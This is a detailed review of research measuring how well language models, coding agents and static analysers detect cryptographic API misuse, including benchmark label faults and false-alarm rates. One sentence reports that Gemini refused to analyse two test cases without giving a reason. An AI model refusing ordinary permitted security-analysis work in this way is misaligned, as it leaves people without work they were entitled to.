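On CryptoAPI-Bench, GPT-4o-mini flagged 141 of the 144 flawed programs and all 37 safe ones. On the OWASP programs, it flagged all 477 flawed ones and all 498 safe ones. It also flagged every safe program in the third set. A tool that flags every program has 100% recall, and its precision equals the share of flawed programs in the set. If that share is p, its F1 score is 2p / (1 + p). The last column below gives this score.

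| Test set | Flawed | Safe | CryptoGuard F1 | GPT-4o-mini F1 | F1 for always answering "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoAPI-Bench | 144 | 37 | 84.8% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| MASC selection | 29 | 1 | not tested | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| OWASP selection | 477 | 498 | 92.9% | 65.7% | 65.7% |

GPT-4o-mini's lead on CryptoAPI-Bench is therefore not evidence that it can detect misuse. Labeling every program flawed would have scored a point higher. GPT-4o-mini's score dropped on the OWASP programs because about half of them are safe. CryptoGuard cleared 471 of the 498 safe OWASP programs and 18 of the 37 safe programs in CryptoAPI-Bench. Snyk Code also flagged all 975 OWASP programs and got the same 65.7%, so this failure is not limited to language models.

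Masood and Vargas Martin suggest that GPT-4o-mini tended to recommend best practices even without misuse, especially in longer programs. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the model also flagged every safe program in CryptoAPI-Bench, where programs are shorter. The prompt probably contributed, because it defined misuse as "deviations from best practices" that an adversary could potentially exploit, and almost any code deviates from some best practice. Firouzi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a different question, and it raised no false alarm in 30 of its 39 answers about the 13 basic safe programs. The wording of the question and the way researchers turn a long answer into a yes or no may therefore have mattered more than the choice of model.

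Masood and Vargas Martin argue that recall should count for more than precision in security because a missed flaw can do serious harm. They therefore also calculated an F2 score, which gives recall more weight and raised GPT-4o-mini's result on the OWASP programs from 65.7% to 82.7%. This weighting is reasonable for a detector that can tell some safe code from flawed code, but here it gives a high score to one that could not, and a developer would still have to inspect every program. CryptoGuard still scored higher, at 92.1%, and took 11 minutes to check the OWASP programs, compared with 71 for GPT-4o-mini.

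A year later Masood and Vargas Martin, in *Beyond Rules*, added Llama 3.0 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested these models and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on random samples of 30 programs from CryptoAPI-Bench, 7 of them safe, and 30 from the OWASP set, 18 of them safe. Llama and Claude flagged every safe program as flawed. Gemini correctly identified two of the 7 safe programs from CryptoAPI-Bench and four of the 18 from OWASP, but it missed more flaws than the other two, including 6 of the 29 in the MASC selection. One of these was `"des".toUpperCase(Locale.ENGLISH)`, which simply produces "DES". On a plot of each detector's rate of correct alarms against its rate of false alarms, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Claude were close to the line for random guessing.

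They also tried to measure the quality of the advice, counting an answer as actionable if it contained any of seven words, such as "should", "must" or "not". By this test, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's responses on the OWASP programs were actionable. But "not" often appears in sentences that give no advice, so the figure is weak evidence that a developer could use the responses.

### Five models and a second look

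Xia, Xie and colleagues ran the most careful of the three studies, *Exploring Automatic Cryptographic API Misuse Detection in the Era of LLMs* (2024). They combined CryptoAPI-Bench with 37 MASC cases, removed programs whose labels they considered wrong or outdated, and replaced the class names with neutral ones. This left 184 programs with about 154 known misuses. Two of the researchers independently read the models' reports and counted a report as correct only if it gave the right cause.

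Xia and colleagues compared two prompts. In the open prompt, they asked the model to find any cryptographic misuse and to refer to MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. In the category prompt, they described six kinds of misuse, such as broken algorithms and hard-coded credentials, and limited the search to them. They sent each query five times because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Repeating a query gives more chances to find a flaw but also produces more false alarms, so they added a self-check. They gave the model the code again with its earlier answers and asked it to look for false alarms among them, without outside information such as the result of running the program.

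The table shows each model's precision in the four settings, and its recall in the last one.

| Model | Open prompt | Category prompt | Open prompt and self-check | Category prompt and self-check | Recall in last setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
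| CodeLlama 34B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 was the stronger model in general use, but it initially did much worse than GPT-3.5 on these tests. Xia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 mostly looked for insecure values in the calls and stopped when it found one. GPT-4 also checked whether each call suited its purpose, but the tiny test programs had no real purpose, so it had to guess one and was often wrong. When a method used the outdated hash MD2, GPT-3.5 reported the hash, while GPT-4 treated the method as password hashing and reported a missing salt, although nothing in the code involved passwords.

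The category prompt ruled out some of these invented misuses. With the open prompt, GPT-4 reported missing padding for RC4, a cipher that needs none, and Gemini recommended protecting an RSA public key as if it were secret. Across the five models, the open prompt produced 33% more false alarms than the category prompt.

The self-check improved GPT-4's precision more than the categories did, raising it from 0.48 to 0.83 even with the open prompt. In one program, both GPT models had reported a variable called `DEFAULT_CRYPTO` as a hard-coded key. Its value was "RC4", the name of an algorithm, and both models withdrew the report during the self-check. They also tended to withdraw a mistaken claim that Java's standard key generator uses insecure random numbers by default. However, with the open prompt, the self-check also increased the number of flawed programs that DeepSeek-Coder missed altogether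 from 6 to 20.

Xia and colleagues put each program into only one group and counted a flawed program with a wrong diagnosis as a false positive, so the false negatives include only the flawed programs for which the model reported nothing. For GPT-4, the usual recall formula, true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives, would give 83 / (83 + 4), or 95%, in the first setting and 137 / (137 + 9), or 94%, in the last. Recall would hardly change, although GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 54 more programs in the last setting. The printed recall is more informative because it divides the true positives by all the known misuses, about 154, and so rises from 0.54 to 0.90.

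Most of GPT-4's gain in precision came from naming the right flaw in flawed code. About 30 of the 184 programs were safe. Based on the same counts, GPT-4 must have misdiagnosed about 67 flawed programs in the first setting and raised alarms on about 21 safe ones. In the last setting, it misdiagnosed about 8 and raised alarms on 13. It was therefore still flagging more than 40% of the safe programs, which is hard to see from the headline precision of 0.87 because so few programs were safe. In the first setting, GPT-3.5 made about 32 wrong diagnoses and raised 22 alarms on safe programs, so GPT-4 initially trailed it almost entirely because it misdiagnosed more flawed programs.

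All five models did well on the MASC cases, where CryptoGuard found 11 of 37 misuses, CogniCrypt 9 and SpotBugs 22. In 11 cases, models correctly worked out values that a program had assembled or altered, and in five they recognised certificate checks with meaningless conditions. This is good evidence that these models could still detect misuses rewritten in ways that defeat many fixed rules. Including the MASC cases also biases the overall comparison against the analysers, because Ami and colleagues designed these cases to expose analysers' weaknesses. CryptoGuard's 26 misses on them could account for about 17 percentage points of its lost recall on the combined set.

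### Faults in the answer keys

Many programs in CryptoAPI-Bench have class names that indicate what they test, such as `UntrustedPRNGCase1` (PRNG stands for pseudorandom number generator) and `LessThan1000IterationPBE`. Unlike an analyser with fixed rules, a language model processes these names along with the rest of the code. In the study by Firouzi and colleagues, output from GPT-3.5 included the remark that the name `EcbInSymmCryptoCorrected` suggested ECB mode although the code used CBC.

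The names can also mislead a model. The safe RC2 example comes from a class called `BrokenCryptoABPSCase4`, so a model that relied on the name would raise a false alarm. Masood and Vargas Martin kept the original names, which may have contributed to GPT-4o-mini flagging everything, and planned to anonymise them in later work. Of the three groups, only Xia and colleagues reported removing these hints.

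Other labels are wrong or out of date. `UntrustedPRNGCase1` prints a number from Java's ordinary random number generator. The number doesn't need to be secret, but the benchmark counts this as a misuse because Afrose and colleagues treat any use of that generator as a vulnerability. The OWASP Benchmark counted AES in ECB mode as secure until somebody reported the mistake in March 2020, according to Ami and colleagues.

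The test case `LessThan1000IterationPBE` makes a key from a password with 1,020 rounds of hashing. The benchmark labels it safe under the old threshold of 1,000, which is far below current advice. GPT-3.5 did badly in this category partly because it sometimes read the count correctly as 1,020 and then stated that this was less than 1,000. The benchmark counts that warning as wrong, but a developer who raised the count in response would have had a safer program.

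Many programs also contain flaws that the labels do not mention. From the models' reports, Xia and colleagues concluded that 112 of their 184 programs might have more than one problem. They confirmed additional misuses, such as keys that were too short, in 26. Another 15 did things that no real program would do, such as loading a store of keys straight from a web address, and 7 were incomplete, for example creating a key and never using it. The models' other extra reports did not identify misuse but contained useful advice for making the code safer. A researcher who relies on the labels will count a correct report of any of the confirmed but unlisted misuses as an error.

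Masood and Vargas Martin found that the list of labels has entries for two files that do not exist and leaves out some existing files. Scoring the two nonexistent files as missed flaws would slightly lower every detector's recall.

CryptoAPI-Bench has been public since 2019, so the models may have seen it in training. All three groups thought this was unlikely to have mattered much. Xia and colleagues found that only 0.3% of the answers contained the benchmark's own description of the flaw. Firouzi and colleagues noted that these descriptions are in a separate file, and that GPT-3.5 would probably have done better on iteration counts if it had memorised the answers. Masood and Vargas Martin pointed to the many false alarms. These arguments make word-for-word copying unlikely. But a model could learn from the programs without seeing the separate file, because the class names reveal much of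 the answer, and it could still make mistakes after partly learning the test.

Schlichtig, Wickert and colleagues (2022) argue in *CamBench* that existing benchmarks are significantly biased because researchers created them alongside their own detectors. Any such bias in CryptoAPI-Bench should favour CryptoGuard and make the test harder for language models. The benchmark's large share of flawed programs has the opposite effect, because it favours whichever detector raises the most alarms.

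### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tests with models released in 2025 or 2026. The newest model in the three studies is Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024. Two related papers from 2026 measure other things. Elsayed and colleagues translated 20 CryptoAPI-Bench cases into Rust and used them to test a rule-based analyser, which found 14 of 18 misuses and raised no false alarms. *CIPHER* (2026) measures how often models write insecure cryptographic code, not how well they find flaws in existing code.

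Indirect evidence suggests that current models would do better. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on cryptography and found that the best matched or surpassed human experts at recalling concepts and exploiting common vulnerabilities. Models with that knowledge should make fewer mistakes like accepting IDEA or demanding padding for RC4. In November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, a much later successor to Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 75% on Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs. The leading model scored 80%. But neither result shows how often a current model would flag safe cryptographic code, the main weakness in 2024.

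Running a current model on the original CryptoAPI-Bench would not settle this either, because earlier scores were already near 100%. GPT-3.5 averaged 94.6% with revised prompts, and *CryptoLLM* (Baek, Lee and Kim, 2024) reached 93.5% with a specially trained model that read only the relevant slices of code. To score 100%, a model would also have to reproduce the benchmark's many doubtful labels, including those that treat printing a random number as a misuse and 1,020 rounds of hashing as enough.

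## Language models on labelled files from real projects

Files from real projects are much longer than small test programs. They also contain comments, meaningful names and surrounding code that can show what a key or a hash is for, and test programs mostly lack these. Xia and colleagues tested their five models, all released in 2023, on files from Apache projects and compared the results with those on the purpose-written programs.

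The files come from ApacheCryptoAPI-Bench, which Afrose and colleagues built from early versions of ten Apache projects. The projects range from 5,116 lines of code to 311,856 in the largest, Spark. Afrose and colleagues documented 121 uses of cryptographic functions, 88 of them misuses, and recorded the file, method and line of each. For 79 of the 121 uses, all the relevant code is in one method. Xia and colleagues reduced the 88 misuses to 53 and otherwise kept their earlier design, with five queries per file, an open or a category prompt, and an optional self-check.

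### Fewer false alarms and more misses

With the open prompt and no self-check, GPT-4 found 47 of the 53 known misuses and raised 28 false alarms, for a recall of 89% and a precision of 63% (47/75). With the category prompt and the self-check, it found 45 and raised 3 false alarms, for a recall of 85% and a precision of 94% (45/48). Its F1 score rose from 0.73 to 0.89 because it raised 25 fewer false alarms and missed only two more misuses.

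The category prompt alone halved GPT-4's false alarms to 14 and raised the number of misuses it found by one, to 48. Adding the self-check cut the false alarms to 3 but also reduced the misuses found to 45. A developer would probably accept that loss, while an auditor who needs to find every misuse might skip the self-check and read the extra reports.

The table compares the models' results on the two kinds of code, using the category prompt and the self-check.

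| Model | Precision, test programs | Precision, Apache | Recall, test programs | Recall, Apache | Found in Apache files, of 53 | False alarms in Apache files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 45 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 41 | 4 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 38 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 37 | 7 |
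| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 34 | 9 |

Precision rose for every model, from an average of 77% to 85%, but recall fell for all except CodeLlama, from an average of 81% to 74%. GPT-4's drop in recall could be due to chance. If the 53 misuses were a random sample of such flaws, its true recall could plausibly be between 73% and 92%.

Xia and colleagues attribute the higher precision to the models' use of context, but the tests also differ in ways that would raise precision. More than half of the safe programs in CryptoAPI-Bench set an unsafe value, such as a constant key or a weak hash, and then replace it with a safe one, which programmers have little reason to do in real code. Each purpose-written program also has only one labelled flaw, so a report of any other flaw counts as an error, whereas for the Apache files the researchers compared each report with every misuse documented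 for the file.

### Longer files

In files of up to 5 KB, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found every known misuse. As file size rose to 20 KB, perhaps 500 lines of Java, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 47% and GPT-4's to 67%. Accuracy here is the share of all verdicts that were right, including verdicts that code was safe. The files still fit within the models' input limits. However, the sample is small, and length may not be the only cause, because longer files probably also contain more complicated code.

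Models with smaller input limits sometimes gave no answer at all. CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for the larger files in two projects, ManifoldCF and Meecrowave. Models that could take 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) often gave empty answers once a file passed 10,000. Xia and colleagues describe one ManifoldCF class of over 12,000 tokens for which GPT-3.5 gave no analysis in two of five attempts. Its other answers contained only two meaningful reports, one of which was a false alarm.

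Current models can take in far more text, so 20 KB is no longer a useful limit, but file size still caused trouble for newer systems. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Coding agents are models that can search a project and run commands. The flaws that the two agents missed tended to be in larger files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both searched for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified the project's own function for this, so they missed a memory leak.

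### The comparison with CryptoGuard

CryptoGuard, the best static analyser in the comparison, found 41 of the 53 known misuses, about as many as GPT-3.5. Xia and colleagues attribute most of its 12 misses to gaps in its rules. For example, CryptoGuard has no rules for message authentication codes, the tags that let a recipient detect tampering. It also flags the weak cipher RC4 but not "ARCFOUR", another name for the same cipher.

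*SAT Comparison*, a page on the study's website, reports that the models found 17 misuses that CryptoGuard missed, and that CryptoGuard found 5 that the models missed. The 17 are probably the 12 known misuses that CryptoGuard missed plus 5 unlabelled ones that GPT-4 found. If so, the models together found 48 of the 53 misuses.

This comparison favours the models because it counts a misuse as found if any of the five models reported it, while CryptoGuard is a single tool. GPT-4 alone found 45 known misuses, only four more than CryptoGuard. Anyone pooling the models would also have to read all their false alarms. In the best setting there were 36, compared with 3 for GPT-4 alone, though some of the 36 may have been duplicates.

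Of the five misuses that only CryptoGuard found, two involved long chains of calls in long files, where the models' results were inconsistent. CryptoGuard traces such chains mechanically, up to its depth limit. The other three were connections over unencrypted HTTP, which the benchmark labels as misuse but some of the models did not classify that way. These three misses reflect a difference in definitions more than a failure to understand the code.

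How each study treated random numbers had a large effect on its count of false alarms. Afrose and colleagues recorded no false alarms for CryptoGuard on this benchmark, but they counted every use of Java's ordinary random number generator as a misuse. Xia and colleagues judged 14 of CryptoGuard's reports about that generator to be false because the numbers had no security purpose. Xia and colleagues' standard is better, since it matches what a developer needs to know. But part of GPT-4's lead in accuracy, which they put at 20.8% over the best analyser, comes from this change in what counts as correct.

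The choice of known misuses probably helped the analysers. Xia and colleagues point out that the labels mostly cover flaws for which analysers already had rules. A model therefore gets little credit for finding other misuses. GPT-4 found five unlabelled misuses, and GPT-3.5 found four.

### What the models recognised

One flaw that both GPT models found and all three analysers missed is in DeltaSpike, an Apache library for Java applications. Shortened, the code is:

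```java
byte[] secureHash(String value) {
  MessageDigest md = MessageDigest.getInstance(HASH_ALGORITHM);
  return md.digest(value.getBytes(UTF_8));
}
SecretKeySpec getSecretKeySpec(String password) {
  byte[] pwdHash = secureHash(password);       // one round of hashing
  byte[] key = Arrays.copyOf(pwdHash, 16);
  return new SecretKeySpec(key, "AES");
}
```

This code turns a password into a key by hashing it once. At a billion hashes a second, an attacker could try ten million likely passwords in a hundredth of a second. CryptoGuard has a rule against low iteration counts, but it checks only the count passed to Java's standard function for password-based keys. DeltaSpike's programmers wrote their own function, so there is no count to check. The models identified the code as a key-derivation function from what it does, and perhaps from names such as `password` and `key`. Afrose and colleagues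 listed only two misuses in DeltaSpike, and CryptoGuard found both, so this one was probably not in the labels.

The models could also work out a cipher's name when a program assembled it from parts. Xia and colleagues give an example from the database Apache Druid, which is not one of the ten benchmark projects:

```java
this.name = name == null ? "AES" : name;
this.mode = mode == null ? "CBC" : mode;
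this.pad  = pad  == null ? "PKCS5Padding" : pad;
this.string = StringUtils.format("%s/%s/%s", this.name, this.mode, this.pad);
```

With the default settings, the result is "AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding". This combination can let an attacker decrypt data without the key if they can send altered messages and observe whether the program accepts their padding. All three analysers had trouble with names assembled in this way. Such code does appear in real programs, but rarely. Of 118,749 calls in Android apps, Olaiya and Nadkarni counted 44 whose cipher name came from this kind of string manipulation.

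Most of the evidence for this ability comes from the 11 purpose-written MASC programs, so it provides little information about how often the ability helps in practice. Xia and colleagues suggest that the ability works because programs usually build cryptographic settings with simple steps from a short list of possible values. A model can follow such steps without difficult arithmetic.

GPT-4 and Gemini also dismissed alarms about harmless uses of the ordinary random number generator, citing the lack of any link to cryptography in the code. They still reported weak random numbers where security depended on them. Distinguishing between these uses is probably the models' most useful advantage, because developers had welcomed none of the seven random-number reports that Zhang and colleagues sent them.

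A judgement about purpose can also go beyond the evidence. ManifoldCF contains a public method that starts a computation with the old hash function SHA-1:

```java
public static MessageDigest startHash() throws ManifoldCFException {
  try {
    return MessageDigest.getInstance("SHA");
  } catch (Exception e) {
    throw new ManifoldCFException("Couldn't encrypt: " + e.getMessage(), ...);
  }
}
```

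All the analysers reported the public method's use of a hash. GPT-4 accepted it on the grounds that the system used the hash only for tasks such as making identifiers or checksums, and never for passwords or signatures. Xia and colleagues counted this answer as correct. But any file in the project can call a public method, and GPT-4 was given only one class at a time. Unless every caller was in that class, GPT-4 did not have enough information to determine how the whole system used the hash. A safer answer would have been that the method is acceptable if no caller uses it for passwords or signatures.

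### The remaining false alarms

Xia and colleagues classified the causes of the false alarms that remained after the category prompt and the self-check. Wrong cryptographic knowledge accounted for 96 of them (41.3%), misread code for 55.2%, and hallucinated or missing answers for the other 3.4%.

These percentages correspond to about 232 false alarms. The five models raised only 36 on the Apache files in this setting and 191 on the purpose-written programs, so the percentages seem to pool both tests. More than four-fifths of the false alarms come from the purpose-written programs.

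Pooling matters most for errors in which a model misread the code. In 63.1% of these errors, roughly 80 alarms, the model reported an unsafe operation although the program replaced it with a safe one before using it. CryptoAPI-Bench has 20 programs with this decoy pattern. Five models reading 20 programs have 100 chances to make the mistake, so these programs alone could account for nearly all of the 80 alarms. The 2023 models do have this weakness, but it was probably not the main source of false alarms in Apache code.

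In some of these cases, the GPT models and Gemini followed the sequence correctly but still recommended deleting the unsafe line. This advice is sensible because a later edit could remove the safe replacement, but it is a false alarm if the question is whether the program is vulnerable now.

The other misreadings are more relevant to real projects. In 15.0% of them, the model overlooked a protection that was already in the code, and in 11.8% it recommended a measure that did not fit the program's purpose. In 7.1%, the model assumed that a method it could not see was unsafe, and in another 2.4% it mistook an ordinary variable for a secret.

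Errors that come from false beliefs about an API may carry over more readily from test programs to real ones, because they can recur wherever a program calls that API. All five models at some point flagged Java's standard key generator, which is secure by default. Four of the five called AES with a 128-bit key weak because longer keys exist, although a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. Some models also criticised SHA-256, a current standard hash function. The GPT models made far fewer errors of this kind than the other three.

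Xia and colleagues suspect that the models learned these errors from the same poor code examples and advice. If they are right, a majority vote among several models would not remove the errors, since four or five out of five would give the same wrong answer. Current models have learned much more cryptography, so these mistakes may be gone, but models trained on similar text could still share others.

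Nonsensical answers were rare and occurred mainly with the larger Apache files. Gemini, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama produced some, even after the self-check. Gemini also refused to analyse two cases and gave no reason.

### A key excused by a comment

The self-check sometimes removed correct reports. Meecrowave, a small Apache server, contains this code, in which the first argument of `SecretKeySpec` stands for the actual bytes of a key:

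```java
transformers.put("Static3DES", new ValueTransformer() {
  // compatibility with tomee
  private final SecretKeySpec key =
      new SecretKeySpec("hard-coded bytes", "DESede");
  ...
```

"DESede" is triple DES, which applies the old cipher DES three times. GPT-4 at first reported both the constant key and the outdated cipher. During the self-check it withdrew both reports on the grounds that the code was meant for compatibility with TomEE, another Apache server, and not for security. Xia and colleagues looked at TomEE's source code, confirmed that the programmers had done this deliberately, and called GPT-4's interpretation reasonable. The benchmark still counts the code as misuse, so withdrawing the reports lowered GPT-4's recall.

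GPT-4 was right about why the code exists. If TomEE encrypts values with this key, Meecrowave needs the same key to read them, so Meecrowave's developers can't fix the problem alone. Chen and colleagues excused the passport protocol and NTLM for the same reason. A detector that ignores compatibility will keep sending developers reports they can't act on.

But the comment doesn't make the key secret. Anyone can read the key in Meecrowave's public source code and decrypt whatever the program encrypts with it. "Compatibility, not security" is also a false choice, since programs normally encrypt values to keep them private. An administrator deciding whether to store a database password this way needs the warning even if the developers don't. GPT-4 should have kept the report and added that the fix depends on TomEE.

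GPT-4 also could not check the comment, because it had only the one class and its own earlier answers, whereas Xia and colleagues could look at TomEE's code. A comment may be out of date or wrong from the start. Code can be misleading too. Olaiya and Nadkarni found apps that displayed a recommended cipher setting, AES in GCM mode, but used ECB. *ALIBI* (2026) recommends keeping comments, because they help models find flaws, but not letting an uncheckable claim outweigh evidence in the code. By that standard, the comment in Meecrowave could be a reason to lower the report's priority, but not to dismiss the report.

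### From selected files to whole projects

These tests used preselected files. Someone scanning a whole project starts with thousands of files, most of them unrelated to cryptography, and any of them could trigger a false alarm. Spark's 2,005 Java files contained 27 labelled misuses. A detector with GPT-4's recall of 85% would find 23 of them. If it also raised false alarms on 1% of the other files, or about 20 files, its precision would fall to 53%. With false alarms on 5% of the other files, its precision would be below 20%.

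A simple text search could first select the files that use a cryptographic library, which would remove most of the irrelevant ones. It could also remove relevant ones, such as a file that generates login codes with an ordinary random number generator and never mentions cryptography.

A model that reads one file at a time also misses flaws that involve several files. Researchers have since built detectors that give the model relevant code from other files, including one by Cho and colleagues for Python. CryptoGuard already scans whole projects, and Afrose and colleagues ran it on Spark in 89 seconds.

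Tests from 2025 and 2026 come closer to whole-project conditions, but they leave gaps in testing for cryptographic misuse. Andersson and Monperrus scanned 328 whole Go projects for such misuse, but without language models or labels. *CryptoScope* (2025) describes a model-based detector for logical errors in cryptographic code and tests it on 92 labelled samples in 11 languages. The samples include security puzzles and invented cases as well as real flaws. The detector also found nine new flaws in 20 open-source projects, but such a scan can't show how many it missed.

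*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) ran an agent called Snitch on three whole projects with three models. Snitch did worse than the static analyser Bandit, but the study used Bandit's reports as the correct answers, so no other tool could have beaten it.

The best evidence on whole projects comes from Li and colleagues, although none of the eight kinds of flaw they studied is cryptographic. They collected 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects, such as memory errors and ways for an attacker to inject commands. On the 110 flaws in C and C++, the agents found far more than the static analyser CodeQL:

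| Tool | Flaws found, of 110 | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 66 | 163 | 40% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 244 | 27% |
| CodeQL | 15 | 1,131 | 1% |

These precision figures may be too low, because Li and colleagues counted a warning as false if it did not match a known flaw, even if it might have been a new one. Newer models have also replaced both models in the table. Still, the agents missed about 40% of the flaws, and most of their warnings matched no known flaw. GPT-4's 94% precision on selected Apache files is therefore a poor guide to the precision a developer would get when scanning a whole project.

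Li and colleagues then ran their 11 tools, including four static analysers, on 24 current projects or parts of projects. They examined 6,442 of the warnings and judged 5,896 (92%) to be false. Codex did most of the labelling and people checked a sample, which is a concern because Codex was also one of the tools tested. Costs varied widely, and one specialised detector built on an older Claude model cost up to $1,248 to run on a single project. Another run took more than three days.

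Many of the agents' misses in C and C++, like the memory leak in the 17,000-line file, occurred because the agent did not know which of the project's own functions mattered. When Li and colleagues supplied a complete list of the functions that reserve and release memory, Claude Code's recall for memory leaks rose from 80% to 96%, and Codex's from 68% to 90%. With the same list, CodeQL's recall rose even more, from 6% to 56%.

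## Detectors that combine program analysis with a language model

A hybrid detector uses static analysis to trace values through a project and gather the code and facts relevant to each cryptographic call. A language model then judges this material, including what each value is for. Olaiya and Nadkarni suggest a related division, in which analysers identify the calls they can't reason about and language models handle these unusual cases.

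Python programs especially need this help because a Python variable can hold any type of object, and programmers seldom have to declare the type. A call to `update()` may feed data to a cipher or to a hash function, so a tool has to determine where the object came from to apply the right rule. Cho and colleagues built CRYPTBARA to handle such code and presented it in November 2025.

### One program, step by step

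This program, adapted from an example by Cho and colleagues, encrypts a message with a key made from a password:

```python
SALT = b"12345678"

def derive_key(password):
    return hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password, SALT, 1000)

def encrypt_data(key, text):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)
    return cipher.encrypt(text)

def handle_request():
    key = derive_key(b"secret")
    return encrypt_data(key, b"sixteen byte msg")
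```

CRYPTBARA first looks for calls to 204 cryptographic classes and functions, which its developers collected by hand from popular Python libraries. Here it finds the calls that derive the key, create the cipher and encrypt the message. It then collects six kinds of fact about them:

| Kind of fact | In this program |
|---|---|
| Object behind a call | `cipher` comes from `AES.new`, with ECB mode |
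| Use of the result | `encrypt_data` returns the ciphertext immediately |
| Direct callers | `handle_request` calls both other functions |
| Origin of arguments | `key` is the output of `derive_key` |
| Constants | The password, salt and message are all fixed |
| Call chain | `handle_request` leads to `encrypt_data`, then to `AES.new` |

It finds the object behind a call by backward slicing, as CryptoGuard does for keys. It follows results forward only one step, which keeps distant and probably irrelevant code out of the prompt.

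The prompt contains the code, these facts and eleven rules. The rules forbid weak ciphers, short public keys, weak hashes, unsafe modes, hard-coded keys, ordinary random number generators, predictable seeds, fixed initialization vectors, fixed salts, low iteration counts, and encryption that can't detect tampering. The example breaks five of them because it uses ECB, a key made from a constant password, a fixed salt and only 1,000 iterations, and has no protection against tampering. A model that saw only `encrypt_data` couldn't detect that the key is predictable.

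None of the eleven rules covers `verify=False`, which switches off certificate checks, although the paper gives it as an example of misuse. The rule on iteration counts accepts 100,000 rounds, which is laxer than the OWASP advice that Cho and colleagues cite. CRYPTBARA later reported a live project that used exactly 100,000, so the model does not seem to have applied the rule as written.

CRYPTBARA sends the prompt to GPT-4o-mini five times and takes the majority verdict. If each answer were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Voting does not help when the model makes the same mistake every time, but it avoids a problem in the study by Xia and colleagues, who pooled five answers and so included the false alarms from all of them.

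### Results against Python analysers

Cho and colleagues compared CRYPTBARA with two static analysers for Python, LICMA and Cryptolation. *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* (2021) introduced LICMA and used it to check 895 popular projects for common misuses of five cryptographic APIs. Frantz, Xiao and colleagues introduced Cryptolation in *Methods and Benchmark for Detecting Cryptographic API Misuses in Python* (2024). It starts from the libraries a file imports, follows their use forward and backward through the file, and infers the values of variables without running the program.

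Cryptolation's developers also wrote PyCryptoBench, a set of 1,836 test files of at most ten lines each. Cho and colleagues removed the files unrelated to cryptography, which left 96 flawed and 540 safe ones. They also assembled 47 files from more than 20 real projects by finding commits that fixed a misuse, taking 26 flawed files from before the fixes and 21 safe ones from after.

| Test set | Tool | Misuses found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
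|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCryptoBench | CRYPTBARA | 94 of 96 | 7 | 93.07% | 97.92% | 95.43% |
| PyCryptoBench | Cryptolation | 56 of 96 | 0 | 100% | 58.33% | 73.68% |
| PyCryptoBench | LICMA | 10 of 96 | 0 | 100% | 10.42% | 18.87% |
| Real files | CRYPTBARA | 21 of 26 | 3 | 87.50% | 80.77% | 84.00% |
| Real files | Cryptolation | 18 of 26 | 7 | 72.00% | 69.23% | 70.59% |
| Real files | LICMA | 0 of 26 | 0 | none | 0% | 0% |

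The PyCryptoBench result is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark's safe files are so easy. Frantz and colleagues write that some contain no cryptographic library and the others import one but never use it. Neither kind tests whether a detector can recognise a correct cryptographic call. CRYPTBARA's seven false alarms were all on files that merely imported something like the old `md5` module. Skipping files without any cryptographic call should have prevented all seven.

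There are few real files, but they are a better test because the safe ones contain repaired code. CRYPTBARA found only three more misuses in them than Cryptolation. Its clearest lead was in the choice of algorithm, where it found 7 of 8 misuses and Cryptolation found 3. This group included most of the flaws that involved several functions. Cryptolation found more flaws in keys and random numbers, 13 of 15 against 11, but it also raised five false alarms to CRYPTBARA's one. Cho and colleagues attribute all five of CRYPTBARA's misses to patterns missing from its rules. The prompt restricts the model to the listed rules, so it can miss a flaw they don't cover even if it could otherwise recognize that flaw.

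The comparison also leaves out what may be the strongest competitor, CryptoPyt, a newer Python analyser that traces values and detects 17 kinds of misuse. Cho and colleagues asked for its code but could not obtain it.

### What the model, the rules and the facts each contributed

Cho and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on PyCryptoBench with parts of the prompt removed:

| Prompt contains | Misuses found, of 96 | False alarms, of 540 safe files | F1 |
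|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 70 | 1 | 83.83% |
| Code and facts | 65 | 2 | 79.75% |
| Code and rules | 89 | 7 | 92.71% |
| Code, facts and rules | 94 | 7 | 95.43% |

With the code alone, GPT-4o-mini beat Cryptolation by about 10 points. Adding the rules gained another 9 points, and adding the facts to the rules gained fewer than 3. Adding the facts without the rules lowered the score. Cho and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble interpreting so much detail without the rules to indicate what to look for. The small gain from adding the facts to the rules may not come entirely from the facts, because the full prompt also guided the model through step-by-step reasoning.

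This test probably understates the value of program analysis. A model given a whole ten-line program gains little from a note about where the key came from. Cho and colleagues did not repeat the test on the real files, where such notes should help more.

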